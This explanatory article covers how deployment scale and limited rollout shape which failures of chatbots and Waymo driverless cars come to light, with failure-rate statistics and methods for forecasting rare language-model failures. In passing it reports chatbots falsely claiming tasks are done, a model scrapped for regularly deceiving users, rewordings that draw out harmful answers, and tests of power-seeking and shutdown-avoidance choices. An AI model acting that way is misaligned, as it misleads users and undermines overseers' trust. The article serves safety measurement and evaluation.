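# How the scale of deployment and limited rollout affect which failures of chatbots and driverless cars come to light

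## What is being released, and what counts as a failure

Companies test chatbots and driverless cars before the public uses them, but testers can cover only a small fraction of what the public will later do. If a chatbot has a fault that occurs once in ten million conversations, a tester who runs 1,000 conversations has about one chance in 10,000 of seeing it. If a billion people each hold one conversation a day with the same chatbot, the fault occurs about 100 times a day.

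Developers usually limit a release at first and widen the limits as their confidence grows. A chatbot might start with a few paying users or short conversations, and a driverless car with a few mapped districts and no freeways. This raises two questions. How do the amount of use and the variety of situations change which failures occur and which ones people notice? And does starting narrow make a system safer, or does it mostly postpone the failures that the limits keep hidden?

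### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one at random, favoring likelier ones. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

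Because of the random draw, the same question can get different answers. The probability that a single answer to a question will show a given unwanted behaviour is called the elicitation probability. If it is one in a thousand, a tester who asks the question once and gets a good answer has learned very little.

Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model that message along with the conversation history, meaning the earlier messages that the chatbot takes into account, and usually some instructions from the developer that the user never sees. A chatbot with tools may also get web pages or the contents of a mailbox. Even if the hundredth message of a long conversation is ordinary, testers are therefore unlikely to have tried the whole input that contains it.

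### How a driverless car operates

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities. Before its cars operate in a new area, Waymo maps the streets down to the kerbs and lane markers. On the road, the car matches the map against readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that fires laser pulses and measures how they bounce back). The software identifies nearby objects, predicts the paths each might take, and plans the car's speed and steering. A second computer can stop the car if the main one fails.

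The cars share their driving software and therefore its faults, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects only one car. Two recalls that Waymo issued in November 2026 covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The fleet isn't quite uniform, though. Waymo's older Jaguars carry 29 cameras each, while its newer sensor set has 13 (Waymo, 2024). An earlier recall in 2026, over freeway construction zones, covered only 3,871 cars because, according to NHTSA (the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator), the others could not drive themselves on freeways.

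Remote staff also help when the car meets something its software cannot resolve, but they do not drive it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they answer requests from the car, and that the driving software may use or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any given time for 3,000 cars. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 161,824 stops for remote help in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about four for every 100 rides.

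Every company that Senator Markey's office questioned claimed that its software would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. According to the senator's report, a federal investigation into an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim.

### Failures and faults

A **failure** is one occasion on which a system does something that its developer or the law forbids. A car fails when it drives past a stopped school bus whose red lights are flashing. A chatbot fails when it tells a user that it has finished a job it never did. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, cited such behaviour as one reason for scrapping its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). The model deceived users regularly, which is presumably why the company caught the problem in testing. Deception that occurred once in ten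 million conversations would have been much harder to catch.

A failure need not hurt anyone. In early November 2026 several Waymo cars failed by driving into a closed stretch of freeway, though the company told Sataua (2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*) that there had been no injuries or collisions. A car can also be in a crash without failing, as when another driver hits it from behind at a red light. A company can therefore have a good record on crashes and a poor one on failures, or the reverse.

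A **fault** is a defect that causes failures under certain conditions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes one that led to the recall of 3,067 Waymo cars. After stopping for a school bus, the cars would in certain circumstances set off again before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or pulled in its stop arm. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that police had seen Waymo's cars fail to stop for school buses at least 20 times, so one fault appears to have caused 20 or more failures.

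Chatbot faults are harder to identify. When a chatbot falsely reports that it has finished a task, the fault might be a tendency, learned in training, to describe tasks as successful whatever happened. Such a tendency is spread across billions of numbers inside the model, so engineers can't trace it to a faulty line of code. They may not be able to tell whether two bad replies came from one fault or two.

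### Exposure and failure rate

**Exposure** is the amount of use a system has had. For a car the natural units are miles or rides, and for a chatbot they are conversations or replies. The **failure rate** is the number of failures divided by the exposure.

A chatbot's failure rate depends on whether failures are counted per reply or per conversation. If a chatbot gives 30 bad replies in a million, its rate is 3 per 100,000 replies. If its conversations average ten replies and none contains more than one bad reply, its rate is also 30 per 100,000 conversations. Someone comparing two chatbots needs to know which figure each company has published.

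Waymo's California filings provide a real example. They count all collisions, including any contact however minor, so these are not failures in the strict sense, but the arithmetic is the same. Hubbard reports 201 collisions over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, compared with 291 collisions in the previous quarter. The cars drove 18% more miles that quarter but gave 3% fewer rides, because nearly half the miles had no rider aboard. As a result, the collision rate fell by roughly 29% per ride and about 41% per mile. Both figures are correct, but the per-mile figure makes the company look better.

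Exposure data can also go out of date. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, pointed out to Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so miles driven two years ago may have been on a rather different system. The same goes for a chatbot whenever its developer replaces the model.

### Context and breadth

The **context** is the situation in which someone uses the system. For a car, it is the road, the weather and the traffic. Some faults appear only under a particular combination of these conditions. In a recall notice, NHTSA (2026) described software that might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road. A car that never encounters standing water on such a road will not show that fault, however many miles it covers.

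For a chatbot, the context is the user, the task, the tools and the conversation so far. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that can go on working after the user has closed the app. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests using them to notice that a television the user bought has dropped in price, check the shop's policy and, once the user approves, start a refund request. This is a very different context from answering a question about the French Revolution, and a model's good behaviour in one is weak evidence of how it will behave in the other.

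Context also affects which failure rate is worth knowing. In *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, Hale (2026) counts 11 occasions on which Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes. Dividing 11 by the number of closed lanes the cars came upon would give a more useful rate than dividing it by all the miles the fleet drove. The number of closed lanes must be far smaller than the number of miles, so the rate per mile looks negligible.

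The phrase "limited context" has two senses, and people writing about chatbots switch between them. It can mean a short conversation history, as when a developer cuts off every conversation after five exchanges, or a narrow set of situations, as when a developer offers a chatbot only to accountants for questions about tax. These limits are independent. A chatbot that stops after five exchanges may still talk with anyone in the world about any subject, and a tax assistant that works with one accountant all day has a very long history. The two limits also block different faults. A cap on length blocks those that build up over many messages, while a restriction to tax questions blocks those that only some other subject would set off.

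**Breadth** is the variety of contexts in which people use a system, as distinct from how much they use it. Waymo added breadth in October 2026 when it extended its service by nearly 250 square miles across five cities and regions (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). OpenAI added breadth when it let Dots sign in to websites with a user's stored passwords, and would have done so even without new users.

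Breadth is hard to measure. The area covered by Waymo's California filings more than tripled in the third quarter of 2026, from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298. As Hubbard notes, this is the area Waymo reports on, and the public version of the filing omits the number of trips in each tract, so the cars may hardly have driven in many of them.

### Limited rollout

A **limited rollout** is a release that the developer restricts by user, place, function or conversation length and plans to widen later. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that OpenAI first released Dots, its always-on AI agents, to subscribers on ChatGPT's expensive Pro plan, then in November to selected subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. Plus subscribers worldwide got access on December 2, 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already told reporters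 to expect a mass-market product for billions of people someday.

Companies do not always set such limits for safety. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) asked Altman why Dots had started with Pro subscribers. Altman said that the feature needed a lot of computing power and that a limited rollout would help OpenAI and its users learn how people actually use it. Learning this may well reveal failures. But OpenAI credited the December expansion to gains in efficiency, and a limit that a company lifts when a product needs less computing power has a different purpose from one that it lifts when the failure rate is low enough.

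Waymo limits its service by place and by type of road. In September 2026 it was gradually opening driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, where tens of thousands of people had signed up (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Engineers call the stated conditions a driverless system is designed for (roads, speeds, weather, area) its operational design domain. A company can narrow these conditions as well as widen them, as Waymo did when it tightened the weather limits on where its cars could run while it worked on a permanent fix for the flooded-road fault.

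### Surfacing

**Surfacing** means that a failure becomes known to someone who can act on it. For a failure to surface, it has to occur, somebody has to notice it, and somebody has to report it. Greater exposure makes a failure more likely to occur, but does not guarantee that anyone will notice or report it.

NHTSA opened a federal inquiry into Waymo and school buses on October 17, 2025, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the prompt. The regulator was therefore acting on a failure that people had seen in the street and journalists had publicised. Remote staff would not necessarily have caught it, because they respond to requests from the cars and do not watch each one continuously. If the software wrongly treats the road past a school bus as clear, nothing triggers a request.

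Chatbot failures mostly happen in private, and some are hard for even the user to notice. If a chatbot wrongly reports that it has cancelled a subscription, the user may only find out from a bank statement a month later, and may then blame the seller. Even a user who works out what happened may just try again without telling the developer.

### The present scale

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 29, 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that the company gave about the same number at a briefing on December 2, up from more than 900 million in February. These are counts of people, so the number of conversations must be higher, and the number of replies higher still.

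Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, Sataua reported, up from more than 400,000 in February. Over the same nine months its fleet grew by about half, from 3,000 cars to 4,488. It had 13 operating areas and allowed freeway rides in five of them until it paused those rides in November, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). (Compton counts 14 cities, probably by dividing up the map differently.) California accounted for roughly 357,000 rides a week in September, so most of Waymo's experience with passengers comes from that state, and people know less about how the cars behave in Nashville or Orlando than the national total suggests.

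The two services thus operate at very different scales. If each of ChatGPT's weekly users held just one conversation a week, a fault that occurred once in ten million conversations would cause about 120 failures a week. At half a million Waymo rides a week, a fault that occurred once in ten million rides would cause one failure about every 20 weeks.

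## Failure rate, amount of use and the chance of at least one failure

The totals of 120 failures a week for ChatGPT and one every 20 weeks for Waymo are averages. If people use a system n times and each use fails with probability p, the expected number of failures is np. The actual number varies around that average, so a fault that causes one failure every 20 weeks on average still has about a 14% chance of causing none in 40 weeks.

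The chance of at least one failure takes another step. A single use goes well with probability 1 − p, and two uses both go well with probability (1 − p)². All n uses go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case at least one use fails, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault that causes one failure in 10 million uses, the formulas give these results:

| Number of uses (n) | Expected failures (np) | Chance of at least one failure |
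| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 100 | virtually 100% |

A one-in-10-million fault has a 37% chance of not showing up in 10 million uses. Beyond about 100 million uses, the chance of at least one failure is so close to 100% that a developer learns nothing more from it. The expected number of failures keeps growing, from 10 at 100 million uses to 100 at a billion.

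### What a clean test rules out

Testers usually have the opposite problem. They know that n uses produced no failures, and they want to know how high p could still be. The usual approach is to find the failure rate at which a clean test would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, more than 95% of tests of this length would have had at least one failure. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound and call this shortcut the rule of three.

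The rule is usually traced to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" in a medical journal in 1983. Surgeons needed it because some were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that a complication missing from one series of patients may occur in the next. They recommended the rule for series of more than 30 patients. For 30 patients, the rule gives an upper bound of 10%, compared with the exact bound of 9.5%.

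A test of 1,000 uses with no failures therefore rules out failure rates above about 1 in 333, and a test of 100,000 with no failures rules out rates above about 1 in 33,000. In a chatbot that holds a billion conversations a day, those rates would mean 3 million and 30,000 failures a day, respectively. Even the longer test can't distinguish a flawless chatbot from one that will fail 30,000 times a day. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10 million would take 30 million uses with no failures.

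The bound is a pessimistic limit, and it is a mistake to treat it as an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 replies for ten kinds of failure and finds none. Adding up the ten bounds of 0.3% gives 3%, but applying the rule once to all ten kinds together gives 0.3%.

Testing many versions can also make a developer too optimistic. If a developer tests 20 versions of a chatbot, each with a true failure rate of 3/n, on average one will pass without a failure by luck. If the developer releases that version because it passed, the 95% confidence level no longer applies to it.

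### How many miles would show that a car is safe

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. They asked whether a company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before release. Their benchmark was the 2013 US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They counted each death as a failure, whoever caused it, a broader definition than the one used here.

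A rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles is a probability of 0.0000000109 per mile. The number of failure-free miles needed is ln 0.05 divided by ln(1 − 0.0000000109), or about 275 million. The rule of three gives the same answer: 3 divided by 0.0000000109. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

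That is the easiest version of the test, since it requires a perfect record and shows only that the cars are no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate to within 20%, and to show that they were 20% better than human drivers:

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
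| No worse than human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 11 billion miles is so large because deaths are rare and a 20% gap is small. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths, and cars that were 20% safer would cause about 99. Luck typically moves a count of 99 up or down by about ten, so the gap of 25 is just wide enough to detect reliably, and even then there is a one-in-five chance of missing it. If the cars were only 5% safer, the company would need 215 billion miles.

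When RAND published its announcement, *Autonomous vehicles cannot be test-driven enough miles to demonstrate their safety* (2016), no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Paddock said in the announcement that even 10 million would be too few to support statistical conclusions. The report recommended simulations, other kinds of test and pilot studies on public roads, and acknowledged that some uncertainty would remain when the cars went on sale.

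### Waymo's record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly RAND's minimum. They drove those miles as part of a public service, so Waymo has been gathering after release the evidence that Kalra and Paddock thought a company could not gather beforehand.

Waymo compares its cars' crashes over these miles with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. It reports about 180 crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected from human drivers. About three crashes caused a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected. These figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

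The human figures come from police reports, which Waymo weights towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For the injury figure, it also adds an allowance for crashes not reported to the police. Waymo claims a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco but only 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because the human rates it uses are 6.71 and 2.49 per million miles. Its own rates in the two cities are fairly similar, at 0.67 and 0.86. If Waymo expands into places where people crash less, its headline percentage could fall without its cars getting any worse.

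The injury result is unlikely to be due to luck. RAND estimated that detecting a 20% improvement in injuries would take 161 million miles, and Waymo has driven much further and reports a much larger improvement. The two count injuries differently, so this comparison is rough. The serious-crash result is based on only three crashes. That count is compatible with a long-run average as high as 8.8, but even 8.8 would be about 85% below the human figure.

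At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even no deaths would be only borderline evidence that Waymo does better. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes, and it reports them only in a "serious injury or worse" category that also includes serious injuries. A separate count of deaths matters because RAND's requirement of 275 million miles assumes there are none. By the same method, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles and two raise it to about 578 million.

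The mix of roads is also a problem. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where it has driven relatively little, and the cities where it operates get little or no snow. RAND's benchmark covers every kind of US road and includes motorcyclists' deaths. A benchmark limited to city streets would be different, so 275 million miles might be too many or too few. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised a similar concern about the cars being confined to mapped urban roads.

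Waymo also pools the miles from all its software versions. It argues that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the miles by version would give weaker statistics. Both points are fair, but the second implies that nobody can yet say much about how often the current version alone causes serious crashes.

Waymo has some evidence about deaths that doesn't depend on mileage. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for the kinds of crashes that people cause, but the simulations can't reveal a kind of fatal crash that only driverless cars would cause.

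### Should the rate or the count decide?

A failure rate can fall while the number of failures rises. If Waymo halved its crash rate and drove ten times as far, it would have five times as many crashes, and its roughly 180 injury crashes would become about 900.

Waymo argues that safety should be judged by crashes per mile, because a growing fleet can have more crashes even while it becomes safer. The best reason for agreeing is that people would have made many of those journeys anyway. Over ten times Waymo's present distance, human drivers would have about 10,000 injury crashes, compared with 900 for Waymo.

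This depends on how many of Waymo's miles replace human driving. A Waymo mile carries about 18% of the injury-crash risk of a human-driven mile, so injury crashes fall overall if more than 18% of Waymo's miles replace human ones, and rise if fewer do. Waymo says that it could cause a net increase in crashes only by raising the total amount of driving by more than 80%, but this is wrong, because if none of its miles replaced human ones, every extra mile would add to the total. The share that replaces human miles is probably well above 18%, because many riders would otherwise have driven or taken a taxi. It is unlikely to be close to 100%, because some riders would have walked or taken a bus, and many of Waymo's miles carry no rider (though human taxi drivers cover empty miles too).

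Bryan Reimer, the MIT researcher, wants a much higher standard. He told Sataua that human drivers are a reasonable starting point, but added, "If you're going to expand, it's gotta be magnitudes safer." A magnitude usually means a factor of ten. Waymo's serious-crash rate is about 19 times lower than the human rate, which is more than one magnitude but less than two. Its injury-crash rate is between five and six times lower, which is less than one magnitude.

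Reimer's reason was that people expect machines to do better than humans. Another reason is that a company that drives ten times as far has to cut its failure rate to a tenth to keep the number of failures the same. Requiring this as a strict rule would be very restrictive. Waymo could not go from half a million rides a week to 50 million without becoming 100 times safer, even if each of those rides replaced a more dangerous one.

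For crashes, the failure rate seems the better guide, as long as most of the miles replace human driving. The number of failures matters more when people seldom make the mistake in question. Human drivers rarely enter a closed freeway lane, so when a Waymo car does, the failure is offset by few avoided human errors. California barred Waymo from freeways over incidents of this sort, despite the company's good record on injuries.

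A failure rate is harder to defend for chatbots, because it is often unclear what people would have done without them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medical symptom might otherwise have asked a doctor, searched the web or done nothing, and each has a different risk.

### A small share of a very large number

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so even this small percentage would be about 1.2 million people a week.

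The number of users has grown, but the published percentage has not been updated. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users above 900 million but gave no new percentage. In August, Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used 0.15% to get a figure of more than 1.35 million people. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion users in September, and 0.15% of that would be 1.8 million people. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the percentage has stayed the same.

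These figures measure how many people need help, not how often ChatGPT fails. The 1.2 million includes anyone who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, even if it replies carefully and gives details of a crisis line.

Even the need is hard to measure. OpenAI has to detect these conversations automatically and acknowledges that its system flags some by mistake. When real cases are rare, even a low rate of false flags can greatly inflate the count. If 1,500 of a million users really are in this kind of danger, a detector that wrongly flags just 1% of the others would add almost 10,000 people to the list.

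OpenAI also estimated that its recent changes had cut by 65% the rate of replies about suicide and self-harm that did not fully meet its standards. It did not give the rate before or after the changes, so nobody can work out the number of failures from this estimate. If 1% of the 1.2 million people got at least one inadequate reply, that would be 12,000 people a week, but at 0.01% it would be 120.

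The 65% reduction can be used for a rough check on whether growth has cancelled out the improvement. ChatGPT's user base grew by about half between October 2025 and September 2026. If everything else stayed the same, 35% of the old failure rate across 1.5 times as many users would give about 53% of the old number of failures. The user base would have to almost triple for failures to return to their old number.

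The available percentages for absolute performance come from deliberately difficult tests. On more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI scored its new model as meeting its standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI picked these conversations because they tend to produce bad replies, so the remaining 9% is not the share of suicidal users who get one. In its documentation for a later model, GPT-5.1, OpenAI describes such tests as closer to a worst case, typically very long conversations in which an older model has already replied badly.

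More recent scores have the same limitation. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports that OpenAI's two August 2026 models scored about 0.93 out of 1 for self-harm on challenging prompts, compared with 0.85 for the older GPT-5.3 Instant. The June update of GPT-5.5 Instant had already scored 0.94, so progress on this test seems to have levelled off over the summer.

Experts also disagree about which replies are inadequate, so measuring a failure rate precisely would require a clearer definition of failure. Clinicians who judged replies in OpenAI's mental health tests agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

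Outside testers have looked for failures directly. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* described test conversations about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts, each linked to a parent's account. ChatGPT is supposed to alert parents to dangerous conversations, but the testers received no alerts from these accounts.

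Twelve trials can be enough to reveal a common failure, even though they are far fewer than 30 million. If alerts worked 80% of the time and each account were an independent trial, the chance of all 12 failing would be about four in a billion.

OpenAI disputed the result. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters story, the company said alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, and most of the tests may have finished before then. The testers replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough. If OpenAI is right about the rest, those accounts all failed for the same reason, so they count as closer to one trial than to 12.

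### What the formulas assume

That dispute is about independence. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ and the rule of three both assume that one failure does not make another more or less likely. The expected number of failures, np, does not require this assumption, because averages add up whether or not the uses affect one another.

Driverless cars that run the same software can easily fail together, which breaks the assumption that failures are independent. Sataua reports that three Waymo cars entered the same closure in the freeway incident of early November 2026. Suppose that failures always came in threes, with the average rate still at one in 10 million. Over 10 million uses, the expected number of failures would still be one, but the chance of seeing any would fall from 63% to 28% because they would happen on a third as many occasions. After n uses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure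 rate would rise from 3/n to 9/n, so a clean record is weaker evidence of safety for a fleet in which many cars can fail at once.

The formulas also assume that p is constant, but a chatbot is much more likely to answer some questions badly than others, and some roads are harder for a driverless car. The formulas still work if testers choose their trials at random from the same mix of uses that the public will later produce, because p is then the average over that mix. If testers instead ask one easy question 100,000 times, the rule of three gives a sound bound for that question only.

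A software update can also change p. If the update is small, engineers will reasonably give the earlier version's clean record some weight, but they can't use the rule of three to work out how much.

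## Estimating rare chatbot failures before release

For a chatbot, p is an average over different kinds of queries. A query is everything the model receives before it writes a reply, including the conversation history. Each query has its own elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model gives a bad answer to it. A model may handle nearly every query safely and still have a one-in-ten chance of failing on each of a few others. A developer who measures these probabilities can spot risky queries even when a test produces no failures.

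### Asking the same question many times

The simplest way to estimate an elicitation probability is to ask the same question repeatedly and count the bad answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this with 313 harmful requests and five small models whose developers had trained them to refuse. They first took one answer per request, with the software always picking the likeliest token. Then they turned the random draw back on and collected 10,000 answers per request. The table gives the share of requests that drew a harmful answer:

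| Model | In one answer | At least once in 10,000 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B failed on one of 313 requests in the first test and on 56 in the second. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe until the repeated sampling showed a difference between them.

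By the rule of three, even 10,000 harmless answers to a request rule out only elicitation probabilities above about 1 in 3,300, and only for that exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without adding any tricks. Some rewordings changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading prejudice, so a tester who asked it 10,000 times would probably have seen nothing wrong. With the worst of the 25 rewordings, the chance was 19%.

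Harmless tasks show a similar pattern. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the objects in a picture. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Getting all four variants right four times each takes 16 correct answers, and the same five models would do that 86% of the time on average.

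If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because the mistakes cluster on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. One attempt per question isn't enough to tell the two apart. The questions are harder for models than everyday ones, though, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had got wrong.

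### Forecasting the worst query

Repeated sampling only helps with queries that the tester already has. A released chatbot will receive many more, and some will be worse than anything in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to estimate how much worse. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They forecast three quantities for a release that will receive n queries:

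- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which becomes the earlier 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ when every query has the same p.

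These measures can differ a lot. If each of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, the worst-query risk is 0.1% and no query comes near the 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

The method starts by measuring the elicitation probability p of every query in a test set and turning it into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. A p of 1 in 10,000 gives a score of −2.22, 1 in 100 gives −1.53, and 1 in 2 gives 0.37. The score rises with p and spreads out small probabilities that would otherwise be bunched near zero.

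Next, let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share falls in a roughly straight line at the top end:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.

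The last step extends the line to queries too rare to be in the test. Let Q be the score that only one query in n exceeds, so that S(Q) = 1/n. Since log(1/n) is −log n, the line gives

−log n = aQ + b

and therefore

Q = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print log n − b in this last formula, but the minus sign doesn't follow from their previous line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) has log n + b. Reversing the two logarithms turns the score back into a probability: p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

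Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and the fitted line has a = −5 and b = −18. For n = 100,000, log n is 11.51, so Q = −(11.51 − 18)/(−5) = −1.30. Then −log p is e^1.30, or 3.66, and p is about 2.6%. The same calculation for other values of n gives:

| Number of queries (n) | −log p | Forecast worst-query risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 9.19 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 5.80 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 3.66 | 2.6% |
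| 1 million | 2.31 | 9.9% |
| 1 billion | 0.58 | 56% |

In this example, each hundredfold increase in queries divides −log p by about 2.5. The worst query in the test fails once in 10,000 answers, so the developer would probably see no failures, but the worst of a billion queries would fail more than half the time. With the misprinted sign, the forecast for 1,000 queries would be 99%, which is inconsistent with the test result, so the error seems to be only in the printed formula.

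The same line gives the other two measures. Setting p to 50% gives a score of 0.37, and about one query in 410 million scores higher. If the line holds for all queries, the average elicitation probability is about 1.8 in a million, so 100,000 queries carry an aggregate risk of about 17%. That is far more than the 2.6% for the single worst query, because many small probabilities add up.

### How accurate the forecasts were

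Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each topic, they had a model write 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful information. They measured the risk from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and used the results to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability that the tested model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate from its token probabilities without sampling any answers.

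The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time. A simpler log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* reports a higher success rate, 86%, for forecasts from about 900 queries to 90,000.

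The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or about 50-fold. If 72% of them were off by one order at most, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders on average, or more than 3,000-fold. Many of these large errors were in forecasts of the tiny probability of one exact sentence, so they may matter little in absolute terms.

A smaller experiment came closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer that contained a key piece of information as a failure. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or about 1.5-fold. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

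Jones and colleagues also tried queries from users who meant no harm. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of developer instructions, such as to act as a health or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power or avoiding being shut down. The worst-query forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. They acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may be a poor guide to what it would do in an open-ended task.

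The larger doubt is whether the forecasts hold when extrapolated much further. The longest of these worst-query forecasts covered 900 times as many queries as the test, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion means covering a million times as many. A curve that looks straight over three orders of magnitude can bend noticeably over six, though Jones and colleagues think this needs only slightly more extrapolation because the line is drawn on a logarithmic scale.

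### When the line gives the wrong answer

Schwarzer and Niekum identified the sources of the errors, one of which makes the forecast too high. With 1,000 test queries, the method treats the highest score as one that about 1 query in 1,000 would exceed. On the logarithmic scale, the highest score in a random sample is on average rarer than that, so the forecast risk climbs too quickly as n grows. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34% of their forecasts were too low. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of the work, describes this bias as favouring safety.

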